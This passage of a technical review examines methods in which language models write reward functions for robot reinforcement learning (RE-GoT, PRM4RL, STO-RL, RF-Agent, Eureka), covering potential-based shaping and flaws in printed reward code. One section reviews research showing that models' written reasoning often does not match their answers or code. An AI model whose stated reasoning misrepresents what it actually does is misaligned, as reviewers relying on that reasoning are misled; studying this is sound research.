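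The other four tasks come from ManiSkill2, a robot manipulation benchmark that supplies expert-written rewards. The paper compares RE-GoT with those rewards and with two other methods in which a language model writes the reward, including Eureka. Over five random seeds, RE-GoT reached success rates of 86.20%, 100.00%, 99.67% and 89.00%, averaging about 93.7%, and beat both language-model methods on every task. Its results were similar to those of the expert rewards except on PickCube, in which an arm must pick up a cube. On that task, the reported success rate was 28.60% with the expert reward and 86.20% with RE-GoT.

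On a task of opening a cabinet drawer, performance fell as training continued past a million steps. The developers suspect that the vision-language model misread the videos and gave bad feedback. If so, this is the same weakness that Baek and colleagues found when GPT-4o scored its own levels, since revising a reward in response to wrong feedback can make it worse.

### Separating the graph from the visual feedback

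RE-GoT changes at least two things at once, the graph and the visual feedback, and tests them separately. It compares prompts with and without the graph on PickCube and on a task that involves opening a cabinet door. Prompts without the graph led to almost no improvement. Adding a few example tasks with their graphs to the prompt improved the rewards considerably, so the best results came from using the graph and the examples together.

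For the feedback, they measured success on three of the RoboGen tasks as the number of iterations increased:

| Task | Direct reward | 2 iterations | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on lamp | 25.0% | 57.5% | 70.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Flush toilet | 90.0% | 90.0% | 95.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Close window | 80.0% | 90.0% | 92.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Across the three tasks, half of the total gain over the direct reward came from revisions after the second iteration. The other half can't all be credited to the graph, because the first two iterations may already include some feedback. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the videos, since a system that wrote eight rewards without watching them and kept the best would probably also improve with more attempts.

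The RoboGen comparison gives RE-GoT more model calls than the baseline. RE-GoT revises its reward over several iterations, with extra calls to build the graph and interpret the videos, while the baseline reward is generated directly. A fairer baseline would use the same number of calls and training runs on direct rewards. Some of the 32-point gain would probably disappear, although the lamp's rise from 25% to 57.5% within two iterations suggests that a good part of it would remain.

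RE-GoT acknowledges that its system still needs some expert knowledge to define the task description and the graph structure. To the extent that people supplied the structure in these tests, the graph ablation removed their knowledge of the task along with the format, much as removing the helper functions did in LAMARL.

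## PRM4RL and STO-RL: turning ordered sub-goals into a shaping reward

An ordered list of sub-goals, like the one in a RE-GoT graph, doesn't specify how to reward an agent for reaching them. A bonus for each sub-goal can encourage repetition, because an agent can often reach the same one many times. Suppose the cup task gives a reward of 1 for leaving the cup on the shelf and another 1 whenever the hand closes on the cup. An arm that grasps the cup, drops it and grasps it again every two steps collects 100 bonuses in a 200-step episode. At γ = 0.99, their discounted total is about 44, while grasping the cup once and putting it on the shelf yields less than 2.

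Agents do find such loops. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal, with no penalty for riding away. The agent rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe the same risk for a robot footballer rewarded for getting the ball.

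### Rewarding changes in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add intermediate rewards without creating such loops. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which should be higher the closer the state is to completing the task. Each move from a state s to the next state s' then adds this to the reward:

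F(s,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

In the cup example, let Φ be 1 while the hand holds the cup and 0 otherwise. Grasping the cup earns 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99. Dropping it on the next step earns 0.99 × 0 − 1 = −1, or −0.99 after discounting, so the loop earns 0 in total. Holding the cup earns 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 per step, so the arm gains nothing by hovering above the shelf, which the weighted sum rewarded.

The same cancellation happens over a whole episode. With each step's reward discounted, the added terms are

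−Φ(s<sub>0</sub>) + γΦ(s<sub>1</sub>) − γΦ(s<sub>1</sub>) + γ²Φ(s<sub>2</sub>) − γ²Φ(s<sub>2</sub>) + … + γ<sup>T</sup>Φ(s<sub>T</sub>) = γ<sup>T</sup>Φ(s<sub>T</sub>) − Φ(s<sub>0</sub>)

Only the first and last potentials remain. The agent can't influence Φ(s<sub>0</sub>), because the episode starts there. If the last potential is zero, shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same.

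This also works from any state in the middle of an episode. If Q*(s,a) is the best return the agent can expect after taking action a in state s, shaping changes it to Q*(s,a) − Φ(s). Φ(s) is the same for every action, so the ranking of the actions doesn't change. Klassen points out that the same identity holds for any policy, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal too.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any added reward without this form changes the best policy in at least one environment. This form is therefore the only one guaranteed to preserve the best policy when the designer doesn't know the environment's dynamics in advance.

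Their paper already built potentials from ordered sub-goals. In one test, an agent on a grid had to pick up four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal, losing 1 point per step. Klassen gives the potential as

Φ(s) = −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5

where n is the number of flags collected and t is an estimate of the steps the whole route takes. If t is 40, the potential starts at −36 and rises by 8 with each flag. It is a rough estimate of the return still to come, and the ideal potential would be that return exactly. What language models add is that they can write such a function from a description of the task.

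### The conditions

The γ in F must be the discount factor that the learning algorithm uses. If F had no γ, grasping the cup would give a reward of 1 and dropping it would give −1, discounted to −0.99, so the agent would gain 0.01 each time it grasped and dropped the cup.

The potential must also depend only on the state. If it counts the flags collected so far, the state has to record them. Otherwise, two situations that look identical to the agent could have different potentials, and the argument about ranking actions would no longer apply.

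Designers most easily overlook the condition that a terminal state must have zero potential, which Grzes (2017) showed in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. If the potential isn't zero, γ<sup>T</sup>Φ(s<sub>T</sub>) remains in the sum as a bonus that depends on where and when the episode ended.

For example, suppose Φ counts how many of the cup task's four sub-goals the arm has reached, and pushing the cup off the far side of the shelf also ends the episode, in a state where Φ is 3. An arm that does this at step 20 gets 0.99<sup>20</sup> × 3 ≈ 2.5. An arm that succeeds at step 100 gets 0.99<sup>100</sup> × (1 + 4) ≈ 1.8, where the 1 is the reward for success. The arm therefore does better by failing early than by succeeding later. If Φ is set to zero at both endings, failure yields 0 and success about 0.37, apart from the constant that both share.

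### PRM4RL: a progress function as the potential

PRM4RL, which Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, presented at the NeurIPS conference, has GPT-4o write the potential. The reward is

R = γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + r<sub>bonus</sub> (if s' meets the success condition)

where Φ is a "progress function". GPT-4o writes everything in one reply, with its reasoning in code comments. The prompt describes the environment as Python classes, following Text2Reward, and asks for step-by-step reasoning explicitly: "Think step by step, add comment for reasoning and thought". It also prescribes the steps:

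1. Split the task into sub-goals of the form "verb + noun".
2. Write a function that determines from the current state which sub-goal the robot is working on.
3. For each sub-goal, write a measure of progress from 0 to 1, and add it to the number of sub-goals already completed.

For instance, Φ would be 3.5 when three sub-goals are complete and the fourth is half done. Because the function reads the current sub-goal from the state, the system doesn't need to call GPT-4o during training. A separate language model converts the sub-goal's name into numbers, which the policy receives as an extra input.

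The prompt again supplies part of the answer. It suggests the sub-goals "move to object", "grasp object" and "move to goal", and gives typical completion conditions for moving and grasping. In the printed example, the task is to pick up an object and move it to a goal, and GPT-4o's plan is those three phrases followed by "release object".

### A progress function that goes backwards

The code in that example shows why the form of the reward matters. Each comment describes something sensible, but the code for every sub-goal has a fault. The progress values in the table are calculated from the printed code for an object 30 cm from its goal.

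| Sub-goal | What the code measures | Progress in a good attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Move to object | The hand's current distance divided by itself, because the "initial" distance also uses the hand's current position | 0 until the hand is within 30 cm |
| Grasp object | The height of the hand, whether or not it is holding anything | 1.6 with the hand 30 cm above the object, 1.1 at 5 cm |
| Move to goal | The remaining distance divided by the distance the object has moved so far | −27 when the object is 1 cm off the table, 2.6 when it is 8 cm from the goal |
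| Release object | A constant | 1 |

Progress should rise from 0 to 4, but it falls as the hand reaches down, drops by 28 when the robot lifts the object, and falls again when it finishes. The third line of the table may not run, because the code reads the object's initial position from the environment, but the prompt lists it under the object. The prompt's instruction, "Do not invent any variable or attribute that is not given", evidently didn't prevent this.

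This function would work very badly as an ordinary reward, because the robot would receive 1.6 per step for holding an empty hand above the object and lose 27 on the step after lifting it. Used as a potential, it leaves the best policy unchanged, because the robot recovers the loss from lifting when it carries the object to the goal. But an untrained robot that lifts the object by accident receives about −28 and usually drops it before getting it to the goal, so it would probably take a long time to learn to lift.

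Zhang and colleagues don't state whether they used this function to train the agent in their experiments. Their good results suggest that GPT-4o often wrote better ones, but a single printed sample with this many errors makes it hard to believe that its progress functions are usually correct in detail.

### What PRM4RL achieved

Zhang and colleagues tested PRM4RL on ten tasks from Meta-World and five from ManiSkill, two sets of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They compared it with three alternatives, using the same learning algorithms and five random seeds:

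- Text2Reward, in which a language model writes a dense reward for the whole task
- ELLM, an earlier method that they re-implemented so that the agent receives a reward for completing each sub-goal
- the expert-written dense reward that comes with each benchmark

PRM4RL did best on nearly every task. On two of the hardest, lifting an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, it succeeded almost 100% of the time, while the baselines stayed below 15%. Zhang and colleagues give the other success rates only in charts.

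The comparison with ELLM is the most informative about the effect of shaping because both methods used the same sub-goals and gave the policy the same description of the current sub-goal. The main difference was that ELLM rewarded only completed sub-goals, while PRM4RL rewarded progress within them. PRM4RL learned much faster. The comparison with Text2Reward is harder to interpret because, for seven of the 15 tasks, Zhang and colleagues reused reward functions that Xie and colleagues had published in 2023, before GPT-4o existed, so some of PRM4RL's advantage may come from a newer language model.

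Three ablations on Meta-World separate the parts of the system:

- With the benchmark's expert reward in place of the model's reward, performance dropped to roughly the level of the expert reward alone. Telling the policy its current sub-goal was therefore not enough to help.
- Without the sub-goal as an input, the policy learned more slowly but still did better than with Text2Reward.
- With the progress function as the reward itself, success rose at first and then fell, even though the agent's total reward kept rising.

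The theory predicts the last result. An agent rewarded at every step for its current level of progress can earn more by staying almost finished than by finishing, particularly if the function scores completion as low as the printed one does. However, this version may also have lacked the success bonus, since Zhang and colleagues describe the progress function as the whole reward. If so, the missing bonus could account for some of the fall.

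None of the ablations changes the prompt, so Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether GPT-4o writes better potentials when it lists sub-goals first, or whether "think step by step" helps. They also don't report how much the functions vary across repeated runs of the same prompt, which would matter at their sampling temperature of 0.7.

Their statement of the theorem doesn't mention that the potential must be zero at the end of an episode, and the printed function ends at 1. This probably did little harm on Meta-World, where episodes last up to 500 steps. At γ = 0.99, a potential left over at step 500 is discounted to less than 1% of its value. An episode that ended early in failure would be more of a problem.

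### STO-RL: an ordering of states, applied to recorded data

*STO-RL* (Gu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), presented at the AAMAS conference, needs much less from the language model. It is for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from recorded episodes without acting in the environment. The tasks are mazes and grids where the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal.

The model, ChatGPT 5.0 by default, receives a map and must return an ordered list of sub-goals with the cells that belong to each. The prompt specifies the output format and hints that the list should cover every non-wall cell and that no cell should appear under two sub-goals. It includes no request for reasoning. For a small U-shaped maze, the model returned three sub-goals: move along the top corridor, go down the connecting passage, and move along the bottom to the goal.

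The list gives each state a position k in the order, from 1 to K. The potential combines this with the time step t and the maximum episode length T:

Φ(s,t) = −(t/T) × (1/k)

The potential becomes more negative as time passes, but more slowly at a later sub-goal. In the U-shaped maze, T is 200 and γ is 0.996. An agent that moves from the first sub-goal to the second at step 100 receives a shaping reward of 0.996 × (−0.2525) + 0.5 ≈ 0.25, while one that stays at the first receives about −0.003. Gu and colleagues prove that the shaping reward is negative for every step without progress if γ is greater than (T − 1)/T, and they choose γ to meet this condition.

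STO-RL then replaces the reward of each step in the recorded data with the shaped one and trains a standard offline algorithm, Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), on the result. Each task has 1,000 recorded episodes, which mix the actions of a trained policy with random ones.

The guarantee applies less directly to this potential than Gu and colleagues suggest. The course notes *Reward Shaping* include a version of the theorem for potentials that change with time, but the agent then needs to know the time. For the mazes, Gu and colleagues list only position and velocity as inputs, so the same movement can have a different reward depending on when it occurred in the recording.

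The potential isn't zero at the end of an episode either. A successful episode of length L has a leftover term of −γ<sup>L</sup>L/(TK). This is fairly harmless in these mazes, because the penalty is smaller than the reward for success, and an agent that runs out of time gets only a penalty. Gu and colleagues use the leftover penalty to prove that shorter successful episodes earn more. But discounting already ensures this for the original reward, so the agent didn't need shaping to prefer a shorter route.

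### Results with correct and flawed sub-goals

On two simple grid tasks, STO-RL and all three baselines found the shortest path every time, but STO-RL needed fewer training iterations. The two mazes with continuous movement were harder. The table shows success rates over 100 trials and mean step counts, with the recorded data for comparison.

| Method | U-shaped maze: success | Steps | Medium maze: success | Steps |
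|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | 49% | 191.2 | 51% | 415.1 |
| IQL without shaping | 24% | 199.3 | 17% | 467.7 |
| Imitation with the same sub-goals | 21% | 198.1 | 58% | 406.8 |
| HIQL, which learns its own sub-goals | 47% | 197.0 | 38% | 416.6 |
| STO-RL | 68% | 195.1 | 55% | 380.7 |

Comparing STO-RL with plain IQL isolates the effect of shaping, because both use the same data and learning algorithm. Shaping added 44 points in the first maze and 38 in the second, the medium maze. Both gains are large, but the first is weaker evidence because both policies only just reached the goal within the 200-step limit. If failed episodes count as 200 steps, successful ones took about 193 on average with STO-RL and 197 without shaping, so being a few steps faster could account for much of the gap. In the medium maze, the limit is 500 steps and successful episodes took around 300. Imitation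 learning scored three points higher than STO-RL there, but a difference that small means little with 100 trials.

To test whether STO-RL depends on good sub-goals, Gu and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.0, Grok 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Max each write a list of sub-goals for the medium maze. Some lists included a dead end in the upper right of the maze. Gu and colleagues report that performance stayed competitive with all four lists, and they show the success rates in a chart.

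ChatGPT 5.0 made this mistake in its own list, so STO-RL's 55% already comes from a flawed ordering. Its sub-goals were the left side, the centre, the upper-right corridor and finally the lower right, where the goal is. The correct route goes from the centre straight to the lower right. Suppose the agent moves one cell per step and reaches the junction in the centre at step 200. Turning into the dead end gives a reward of 0.066 because the list counts it as progress. The correct turn gives −0.0008 because the next cell still belongs to the centre, and the step after that gives 0.10. The first reward therefore favours the wrong turn. But going into the dead end and back out gives a total of −0.0016, because the drop in potential on leaving cancels the gain on entering. The flawed ordering would therefore mislead an agent that looks only one move ahead, but not one that has learned the value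 of the whole route.

Another of the printed lists puts the dead end second, before the centre. With Gu and colleagues' potential, this sub-goal steers the agent away from the dead end, although they describe it as guiding the agent into it. The agent passes directly from the first sub-goal to the third, so turning into the dead end would take it back to the second and lower its reward. A list can therefore be a poor plan and still give a useful potential, as long as its numbers rise along the correct route.

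These errors are mild, and all four lists had most of the order right. A stricter test would shuffle or reverse the sub-goals and measure how much more data the agent needs. Gu and colleagues also say that STO-RL can't correct a flawed list. The experiments don't show that STO-RL needs a language model for these tasks, because the prompt contains the complete map, and an ordinary path-finding algorithm could use that map to calculate the exact distance from every cell to the goal. The method would be more useful where no such map exists.

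### What the guarantee covers

Zhang and colleagues include a proof, based on a 2003 result, that helps explain why a bad potential delays learning without changing its target. For a basic form of Q-learning, adding F to the reward is equivalent to raising each initial estimate of Q(s,a) by Φ(s). The potential is thus an initial guess about which states are valuable, and experience can correct it.

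They present this as a reason to expect faster learning, but the proof also applies to bad guesses. A potential that drops by 28 when the robot lifts the object starts the learner off strongly biased against lifting. The theorem establishes which policy is best but doesn't guarantee that a neural network will find it in the training time available. In offline learning, the agent has only the recorded episodes, so it can't correct a bad guess by exploring.

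Potential-based shaping therefore makes some of the language model's errors much less serious than they would be in a weighted sum. As long as the conditions hold, a missing sub-goal, a wrong order or a badly chosen weight inside Φ can't let the agent gain extra reward by repeating a loop, or change which policy is best.

This protection doesn't cover errors in the definition of success. In both systems the benchmark supplies that definition, and the language model writes only Φ. Someone using the same method for a new task would have to write the success condition or ask a model to write it. Suppose the condition for the cup task requires the cup to be on the shelf but doesn't require the hand to let go. The best policy may then be to keep holding the cup, and shaping would leave that policy optimal.

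If the success condition omits a step, listing that step as a sub-goal doesn't help, because the shaping terms cancel. In PRM4RL's printed example, GPT-4o's plan ends with "release object", but the success condition in the prompt requires only that the object is within 7 cm of the target, so a policy can be optimal under that reward without ever releasing the object.

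## RF-Agent: stating the design first and checking it against the code

The comments in PRM4RL's printed progress function describe sensible measurements, but the code computes something else. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a step for mismatches like this. The language model writes a one-sentence design statement, then the reward code. Once the code runs, the model rereads the code and rewrites the statement to match it. A tree search uses the statements, the code and the training results to decide what to try next. Gao and colleagues presented the system at NeurIPS 2025.

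### From statement to code and back

The prompt contains the task description, the part of the environment's code that computes the observations, and general advice, such as avoiding contradictory reward factors. The model must then state the "design idea and main steps" in one sentence, followed by the code and no further explanation. This structure is much looser than LAMARL's list of questions, because the prompt specifies little about what the opening statement must cover.

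Gao and colleagues give two reasons why the statement and the code may disagree. The model may write code that doesn't do what the statement describes. Or the code may crash, and when the model edits it in response to the error message, the design can change while the statement stays the same. An inaccurate statement could mislead the model later, because the prompts for new rewards include the statements of earlier ones.

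After the code runs, RF-Agent prompts the model again for a new description of the code in fewer than four sentences, covering the factors, the observations they use and how they combine. The prompt includes the claim that the model's earlier statement doesn't fully represent the code. Gao and colleagues call this step thought alignment. The model isn't asked to judge whether the code is right, and the step changes only the statement.

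### The tree search

Each node in the tree is one reward. It stores the statement, the code, the trained policy's score on the real task, and figures showing how each factor's value changed during training. The search starts with a batch of rewards written from scratch, then repeats four steps:

1. **Select.** Starting from the top of the tree, move to the child with the highest selection score, and continue until reaching a reward that has no children.
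2. **Expand.** Have the model write eight new rewards based on the selected one. Two change its structure, for example by adding a factor, and two change only its weights and other parameters. Two borrow factors from high-scoring rewards elsewhere in the tree. One draws on the sequence of revisions that led to the selected reward, and one must have a different form from the rewards in the prompt.
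3. **Train.** Train a policy on each new reward and record its score.
4. **Update.** Revise the values of the rewards further up the branch.

The selection score is

(Q − Q<sub>min</sub>)/(Q<sub>max</sub> − Q<sub>min</sub>) + λ[√(2 log(N<sub>parent</sub> + 1)/N) + σ(v)]

The first term favours rewards that have done well. Q reflects a reward's own score and those of its descendants. In each update, Q becomes 0.3 times its old value plus 0.7 times the highest Q among the reward's children. If a reward with a Q of 2 has a child with a Q of 6, its Q rises to 4.8, so a weak reward that leads to a strong one remains a candidate.

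The square-root term, where N is the number of visits, raises the scores of rewards that the search has rarely visited. Its weight λ falls steadily from 0.4 to 0 over the search. Suppose two children have scaled values of 0.6 and 0.3, and the search has visited the first nine times and the second once. Without σ(v), their selection scores at the start are 0.89 and 1.18, so the search explores the second. Three quarters of the way through, when λ is 0.1, the scores are 0.67 and 0.52, so the search returns to the first.

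The last term is the model's own rating of the reward, v, rescaled by a function σ. To produce v, the model describes how an expert would perform the task and rates how well the reward fits that description, from −1 to 1. Gao and colleagues added this term because early rewards for hard tasks often score close to zero, which otherwise gives the search little basis for choosing among them.

### Results against Eureka and REvolve

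Gao and colleagues tested RF-Agent on 17 simulated tasks. Seven are from Isaac Gym and include making robots run and opening a cabinet. The other ten are from Bi-DexHands and require two robot hands. The researchers compared RF-Agent with Eureka, which revises the best reward function from each batch, and REvolve, an evolutionary method that keeps a population of reward functions. Each method could generate up to 80 reward functions per task on Isaac Gym and 512 on Bi-DexHands.

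RF-Agent trained each final reward with five new random seeds and averaged the highest score from each run. It doesn't report repeating the search, so its error bars show how much training varies for a given reward, but not whether a second search would find one as good.

The table gives average scores on Isaac Gym, scaled so that training directly on the task's score gives 0 and training on the expert-written reward gives 1. The last two columns are calculated from the individual task scores, excluding the cabinet task.

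| Method | GPT-4o-mini, reported | GPT-4o, reported | GPT-4o-mini, without cabinet | GPT-4o, without cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.63 | 2.00 | 0.83 | 1.19 |
| REvolve | 0.67 | 2.03 | 0.88 | 1.11 |
| RF-Agent | 1.70 | 2.68 | 1.25 | 1.34 |

The cabinet task distorts the reported averages. The expert reward succeeded only 11% of the time and direct training 4%, so a difference of seven percentage points counts as 1 on this scale, and RF-Agent's 79% with GPT-4o becomes almost 11. REvolve's reported average with GPT-4o-mini also seems to be wrong, since its seven task scores average about 1.06, not 0.67.

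RF-Agent still leads without the cabinet, but its margin over the next-best method shrinks from 0.37 with GPT-4o-mini to 0.15 with GPT-4o. A better search may matter less when the model writes better rewards to begin with.

On Bi-DexHands, GPT-4o-mini wrote the rewards for RF-Agent, Eureka and REvolve. Gao and colleagues' charts show that RF-Agent matched or slightly exceeded the expert rewards on three tasks: putting an object in a bucket, opening a bottle and stacking blocks. Eureka and REvolve reached less than half the experts' success rate on these tasks.

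Because the benchmarks are public, the team also invented two tasks for the four-legged Ant robot that the language model is unlikely to have seen. RF-Agent succeeded 73% of the time at making the robot lie on its back, against 64% for Eureka and 59% for REvolve. It succeeded 82% of the time at making the robot run to a checkpoint and return, against 52% for Eureka and 63% for REvolve.

The additional prompting is cheap. A search on the Ant task cost $0.32 in model calls, compared with $0.18 for Eureka. Training requires the most resources, taking an average of nine hours per task on Isaac Gym and 40 hours on Bi-DexHands with four graphics cards.

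### Removing the statement and the correction

Gao and colleagues tested the two writing steps on two tasks, Ant and Allegro Hand, using GPT-4o-mini to write the reward functions. The Ant score measures forward speed. The Allegro Hand score counts how many times in a row a robot hand turns an object to its target orientation.

| Version | Ant | Allegro Hand |
|---|---|---|
| Statement first, then correction | 6.22 | 22.52 |
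| No statement before the code | 5.08 | 18.07 |
| No correction afterwards | 5.94 | 18.55 |
| Neither | 4.96 | 14.64 |

This ablation comes closer than those of LaRe, PRM4RL and LAMARL to testing whether prescribed reasoning helps, because it both varies the prompt and trains policies on the resulting rewards.

Comparing the four versions also gives two estimates of each step's effect, one with the other step and one without it. Writing the statement first adds 1.14 on Ant with the correction and 0.98 without it. On Allegro Hand, it adds 4.45 and 3.91. The correction adds 0.28 on Ant with the statement and 0.12 without it. On Allegro Hand, it adds 3.97 and 3.43. The agreement within each pair is some evidence that these effects are real.

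But the ablation has no error bars. The full system's scores are the same as in the main experiment, where the standard deviations across training seeds were 0.90 for Ant and 1.83 for Allegro Hand. The correction's effect on Ant is therefore well within the noise. The Allegro Hand differences are too large for training noise to explain easily, but each version may have had only one search, so a good reward function found by luck could change the results.

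Without either step, RF-Agent did about as well as Eureka, which scored 4.87 and 13.87 with the same model, and worse than REvolve, which scored 5.16 and 18.40. So on these tasks the tree search gave no clear advantage on its own. The search may depend on the design statements, since the model reads them when it combines or revises earlier rewards. But Gao and colleagues didn't test free-form reasoning, so the gain from stating the design first could come from any reasoning before the code rather than from this format.

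*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports less encouraging results from an independent test with a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5, writing the rewards. It added 30 design choices, one at a time, to existing methods on nine tasks, and only four clearly helped. Writing a design statement was not among them, nor was a package combining the statement, the correction and the use of a parent reward. The paper tested these steps in Eureka and two other methods, so the steps could still be more useful inside RF-Agent's tree.

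The same study used design statements in a separate search for a better method on four robot-arm tasks. A version with statements improved success by 0.13 over the starting method, RDA (95% interval −0.01 to 0.25). But that version also used expert demonstrations to check the rewards, and an earlier version with demonstrations and no statements had also gained 0.13. Using the model's own rating to guide a tree search changed success by −0.02 (interval −0.16 to 0.11).

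RF-Agent's lead over REvolve also disappeared in the study's comparison of six published methods. REvolve was the strongest on three of the four sets of tasks, and RF-Agent did not consistently beat any of the others. Each search trained only 40 policies, about half of RF-Agent's usual number, which may put a tree search like RF-Agent's at a disadvantage.

### Whether the reasoning produced the answer

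The correction step assumes that a model's statement of what it is about to do can be wrong. Researchers who study faithfulness ask a related question, whether a model's written reasoning causes its answer or only accompanies it. Turpin and colleagues tested this in 2023 by hiding cues in the input, such as a hint that a particular answer is correct, and checking whether the model's reasoning mentioned them. Their conclusion is the paper's title, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Anthropic's 2025 study of reasoning models is titled *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*.

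Newer work tests structured reasoning, which is closer to the prompts used to write reward functions. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) had 12 open-weight models write an intermediate structure, such as a checklist, before answering. They then edited the structure and asked for the answer again. The structure fully determines the answer in the tasks they chose, so they knew how each edit should affect the answer.

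In one task, the model reads a short Python function, writes down the value of each variable step by step, and then gives the output. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, gave an output that agreed with its own steps 74% of the time, but the two agreed both before and after an edit only 16% of the time. Across all 12 models, also requiring agreement after the edit lowered the rate by roughly 20 percentage points on three of the four benchmarks.

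Somov and colleagues suggest that a strong model can work out the output directly from the function, without relying on its written steps. In a grading task, where the model has to add up the points in a rubric to get the score, the same model's rate fell only from 83% to 70%. The models were generally less likely to follow edits that corrected their mistakes than edits that introduced errors, though the latter can be sensible to ignore.

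These results may not apply to the latest reasoning models, because the team turned off Qwen's built-in reasoning and tested no proprietary models. They do suggest why design statements might help Claude Opus 5 less than GPT-4o-mini. A model that can write a good reward directly from the task description relies less on its own statement. One could test this by substituting a statement of a different design and checking whether the code changes to match.

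Telling the models more firmly to follow the structure helped only a little. The problem largely disappeared when an external tool computed the answer from the structure. Reward programs already work this way, because the simulator computes the reward from the code and the model can't override it. However, it is uncertain whether the code matches the model's stated design.

That link matters less when reviewing a reward, because the code is the complete rule for computing it. A reviewer can read the code and run it on chosen states without knowing what led the model to write it, though predicting what a policy will learn from the reward is harder. A reviewer who reads only the reasoning may approve a reward that differs from the one in the code.

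### A corrected statement that is still wrong

Gao and colleagues' own example of a corrected statement illustrates the danger. The task is for two robot hands, side by side, to pass an object from one to the other. GPT-4o-mini's first statement says that the reward penalises excessive movement. The corrected version is longer and lists the factors one by one, including "a smoothness penalty to promote fluid motion". Condensed to one line, the code for that factor is:

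```python
smooth_movement_penalty = 0.01 * norm(left_hand_pos - right_hand_pos)
```

This penalises the distance between the hands. It doesn't include speed or acceleration, so hands that stay 40 centimetres apart receive the same penalty of 0.004 whether they move smoothly or jerkily. The model may have relied on the variable's name and the comment above it, which both refer to smooth or fluid movement.

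The corrected statement also misdescribes another factor as penalising uneven movements between the hands. The code penalises the difference between the hands' distances to the object. This factor is highest when the object is equally far from both hands, so it falls when a successful pass leaves the object in one palm. The statement also mentions a bonus for passing the object "within a defined threshold", which is 0.1 in the code, but the benchmark counts a pass as successful only within 0.03.

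Later rewards can build on such mistakes. In one revision of this reward, the "smoothness" factor becomes a bonus of up to 1, as large as the bonus for success, for hands less than 10 centimetres apart. One of the best rewards that Gao and colleagues print for the task, evidently a descendant of this one, keeps that factor. Bringing the hands together may well help them pass an object, so a reward whose code doesn't do what the reasoning says can still train a good policy. But anyone who relied on the stated reasoning would misunderstand why the reward worked.

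The stated design of another revision rewards smooth trajectories, but the code does roughly the opposite. Its smoothness factor is −exp(−0.2 × object speed), which is −1 when the object is still and about −0.82 at one metre per second, so the reward rises as the object moves faster. Human summaries can also be wrong. Gao and colleagues describe this revision as introducing a grasping angle, but the code contains only a grasping radius.

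Even a perfect correction would leave these factors in place, because it changes the statement but not the code. For LaRe's "upright" factor, it could at best have produced an accurate description of a factor that favours lying down. The model might detect the problem when it later revises the reward, but no step requires it to check.

*MLREF* can correct the code instead of the stated design. Before writing the code, its model writes a specification for each reward factor that gives its name, inputs and purpose. One of its four revision operations keeps the specification and changes the code, for instance to fix an incorrect structure. *MLREF* reports improvements over Eureka and RF-Agent of 25.2% on locomotion tasks and 6.6% on manipulation, though it also changes how the system stores, weights and reuses factors. Changing the code is the better remedy when the stated purpose is right and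 the code is wrong. With either remedy, the model or a reviewer first has to notice the mismatch. Running the smoothness factor on slow and fast movements would have exposed it before any training.

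## Eureka, RDA and LEARN-Opt: revising the reward after training

Training an agent on a reward may reveal faults that reading or running the code did not. A system that can train on a reward, look at the result and write a better reward may not need a carefully structured prompt. Eureka, the best-known system of this kind, started without such a prompt.

### Eureka: general tips and 80 attempts

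*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives GPT-4 a short task description, such as to make the ant run forward as fast as possible, along with the environment's source code and general tips on writing rewards. The prompt includes an instruction to return the code directly, but no task-specific advice, sub-goals or template to fill in.

One of Eureka's tips to GPT-4 is to return the value of each factor as well as the total reward, which lets Eureka track the factors during training. In each of five rounds, GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions and Eureka trains a policy on each. Eureka keeps the reward function whose policy does best on a given measure of success. It then shows GPT-4 the code, the success score and the value of each factor at several points in training. For the next round, GPT-4 writes 16 revisions, which may change a factor's weight or formula, or add a new factor.

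In the cup task, the feedback on the original weighted sum might look like this. The numbers are invented, and the factor values are totals over a 200-step episode.

| | Early in training | Midway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| f2, cup held | 2 | 90 | 195 |
| f4, cup left on the shelf | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Success rate | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The arm has learned to hold the cup and never lets go. These figures suggest that the weight on f4 is too small, which the planning steps did not indicate. GPT-4 could increase the weight, or stop giving the bonus for holding the cup once it is above the shelf.

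The prompt for revisions has more structure than the first one. It instructs GPT-4 to analyse each factor before writing any code and gives rules for the analysis. For example, if a factor's value hardly changes during training, GPT-4 should consider rescaling or removing it. (*MLREF* uses almost the same rules.) Eureka therefore prescribes some steps for revisions, when the model has data from training, but none for the first reward function, when it has only the task.

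Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks, nine from Isaac Gym and 20 from Bi-DexHands. Its rewards outperformed the benchmarks' expert-written rewards on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. This is a strong result for a prompt with no sub-goals, but the experts' rewards may not have been tuned as much as Eureka's. Eureka could try 80 rewards per search, restart the search five times, and use the success measure to choose among the rewards.

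Two ablations suggest that Eureka's gains came from revision as well as from the number of attempts. With 32 rewards in total, two rounds of 16 did better than 32 first attempts. When the feedback to GPT-4 included only the success score and not the factor values, the average normalised score on Isaac Gym fell by 28.6%. Eureka succeeded without planning steps in the first prompt, but neither ablation tested whether adding them would help.

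Eureka also needs someone to supply the success measure. This is easy when the task is to run fast, but writing the measure may require knowledge of the simulator's internals. In a later NVIDIA release of Eureka, the measure for the Ant task uses an internal variable that the observation function doesn't expose. The measure can also omit something important. If it checks only where a package ends up, a policy that throws the package scores as well as one that delivers it gently.

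### RDA: judging the behaviour against each sub-goal

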